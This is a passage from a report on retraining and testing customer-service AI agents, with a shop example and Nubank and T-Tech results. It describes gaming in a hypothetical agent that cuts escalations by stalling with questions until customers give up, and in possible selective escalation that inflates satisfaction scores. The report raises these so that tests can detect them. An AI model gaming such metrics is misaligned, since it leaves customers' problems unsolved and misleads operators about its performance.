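where f is the prediction, s is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, β is the strength of its influence, and δ is the penalty. In the shop, s = 0.10 and β = 0.5. With no penalty the prediction settles at 0.10/0.5 = 0.20. With δ = 0.5 it settles at 0.10, the rate without any offers. A large enough penalty makes retraining settle however strong the positive feedback is, although the final prediction may then be too small.

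The shop can work out β from its own history. The rate fell by 10 points and then by 5, so β is 5/10 = 0.5, and s is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10. This works only if nothing else changed in those months. Hardt shows that the calculation fails when the environment shifts, as it usually does in a shop. Making the offer to randomly chosen customers would measure its effect more reliably.

The part of the outcome that stays the same whatever the agent predicts can still be wrong. Customers who believe a plausible wrong answer don't escalate, regardless of the agent's prediction, so retraining on escalations could converge on a model that ignores these customers.

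### When products and policies change

Old corrections can become wrong when a policy changes. If the shop shortens its refund limit from ten working days to five, it has to update the refunds page, every entry that mentions ten days and any training examples that quote the figure. It also has to update its tests, or an outdated test may block a correct new version of the agent.

Each correction should therefore carry a date and a link to the rule or software version it depends on, so that staff can find everything that relied on a rule when it changes. Hazoom and colleagues' system lets staff withdraw one entry without affecting the rest, but the researchers haven't solved how to detect outdated entries. Laskar and colleagues suggest flagging an entry when operators start answering the same question differently, but they haven't tested this. A different answer might also be a one-off exception,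 such as accepting a torn shirt, rather than a new policy.

The model's weights are the hardest to update, because nobody can look up which learned habits depend on the ten-day rule. T-Tech's agent looks up its facts, so it should cope with a changed page better than an agent that has memorised them. But Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too short to establish how well the agent handles changes over a longer period.

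### A test for real improvement

Suppose the shop is considering two new versions of its agent, both of which cut escalations from 2,000 to 1,500. The first solves 500 more cases itself. The second asks extra questions until 500 customers give up, 300 of them with unsolved problems. Assume that operators solve every case they receive, and that 10% of customers with solved problems return within two weeks, compared with 40% of those with unsolved problems.

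| Out of 10,000 customers | Old version | Solves 500 more | Makes 500 give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Problems left unsolved | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Customers who return | 1,360 | 1,360 | 1,450 |

The better version saves operators time without leaving more customers' problems unsolved. It doesn't reduce repeat contact here, because operators would have solved those 500 cases anyway. The test must be able to distinguish this version from the other one.

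The shop should randomly assign customers, not conversations, to each version of the agent, so that someone who returns gets the same version. It should then compare everyone assigned to each version, not just the conversations each version closed, because the new version changes which ones close. Both groups also share a queue for human staff, so fewer escalations in one group shorten the wait for the other, which can hide part of the benefit.

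Tests of each update may miss a one-point drop in the agent's performance, but five such drops add up to five points. To detect this decline, the shop can keep a held-out group of perhaps 5% of customers on an older model and compare their results with everyone else's over several rounds of updates. The older model still needs current documents and urgent safety fixes, and the group's conversations should stay out of training.

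The shop should count repeat contacts through any channel and over more than one period, as T-Tech did with 24 hours, 48 hours and five days. The bad version raises the shop's repeat contact rate from 13.6% to 14.5%. The test needs about 23,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, which would take the shop nearly five months, though a large bank could do it in days.

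**Blind expert review.** T-Tech mixed randomly chosen conversations from all versions and hid the version and the automatic scores from the reviewers. It counted an error when at least three of five reviewers chose the same category. For the shop, the bad version raises the share of unsolved problems from 12% to 15%, and detecting that rise takes about 2,000 reviews per group. With 400 per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, which is small enough to detect serious harm but not this 3-point rise.

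**Required-escalation cases.** Simulated customers are cheaper than a live test, so the shop can expand its paired tests to 100 conversations in which the agent must transfer the customer and 100 similar ones in which it should not. A version that stalls instead of transferring customers will fail many of the first set before it reaches real customers. These cases cover only the problems someone thought to include, so they supplement the live test.

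**A rule for rolling back.** The shop should write this rule before the test starts, when nobody has a result to defend. It might restore the old version at once after any unauthorised payment, or if the agent escalates fewer than 95 of the 100 test cases that require it. It would keep the new version at a fixed end date only if the reviews rule out a rise in unsolved problems of more than five percentage points. T-Tech allowed critical errors in up to 5% of reviewed conversations, but an agent that moves money needs a stricter limit. Even if reviewers find no critical errors in 400 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

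Restoring an earlier version of the agent also requires a record of exactly what was running. Nubank gives its instructions, routines, tool descriptions and other components separate version numbers, so staff can restore one without losing changes to the others.

### Nubank's five deployments

Gupta and colleagues report the broadest set of live results. They measure satisfaction by asking customers how likely they are to recommend the service. The resulting net promoter score is the share who give 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the share who give 6 or less.

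| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in automation rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall in automation for product explanations to temporary failures in requests to the language model.

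All of these gains came without changing the model's weights. In card delivery, staff added the tracking and replacement tools, a routine, limits on length and a way to detect frustration. The gains of 37 and 29 points are relative to a first version with almost no tools, so a company that already has good tools should expect smaller gains.

The agent can also raise its satisfaction score by handing frustrated customers to humans, and the new frustration detector made it hand over such customers. But in card delivery, automation rose sharply at the same time, so selective escalation is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Selective escalation is harder to rule out in debt management, where satisfaction rose by 40 points and automation by only 2.9. The gap between the agent and human experts may also be larger than it looks, because the experts presumably get the harder cases.

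### Why offline scores worked better at Nubank

Nubank scored each version of its card-delivery agent with automatic checks before trying it on customers, such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data and collected a full address. Across versions V0 to V10, those that failed fewer checks also did better with customers. V8 and V10 reduced failures by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points, while V6 barely changed either. The individual checks weren't very accurate. The four for which Gupta and colleagues report test results agreed with the experts' labels in 73% to 89% of cases. Their average could still rank versions correctly if the checks made similar mistakes on each version.

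The evidence for this link is limited because it rests on a handful of versions. Many of them built on earlier ones, so offline and live results could both have risen because the agent gained tools. Nubank also used the checks to discard weak versions, so how those would have done with customers is unknown. The link was also less consistent in other topics. In debt management, failed checks fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40 points. In credit limits, failures on two checks fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5 points.

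T-Tech's template score, by contrast, was higher for the agent that automated less. The most likely reason is that it measured how closely a reply resembled a good operator's, which an agent can achieve without solving the problem. Nubank's checks covered steps that a customer needs, such as finding the card or getting a new one sent.

The comparisons also differed in difficulty. Nubank compared early versions that lacked basic tools with later ones that had them, while T-Tech compared two finished agents with the same tools. Nubank could also use simulated conversations, whereas T-Tech's test stopped after one reply, so it did not cover what the customer did next.

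Some of T-Tech's offline scores were more useful. Ranking its three trained agents by their share of flagged answers gave the same order as ranking them by live automation rate. But the untrained GPT-5.5 would have come third of the four on flagged answers, even though it automated the most conversations. Neither company tested why its scores did or did not predict live results. A company can check its own scores by giving 1% of customers a few agent versions that scored poorly offline, provided those versions pass the safety tests.
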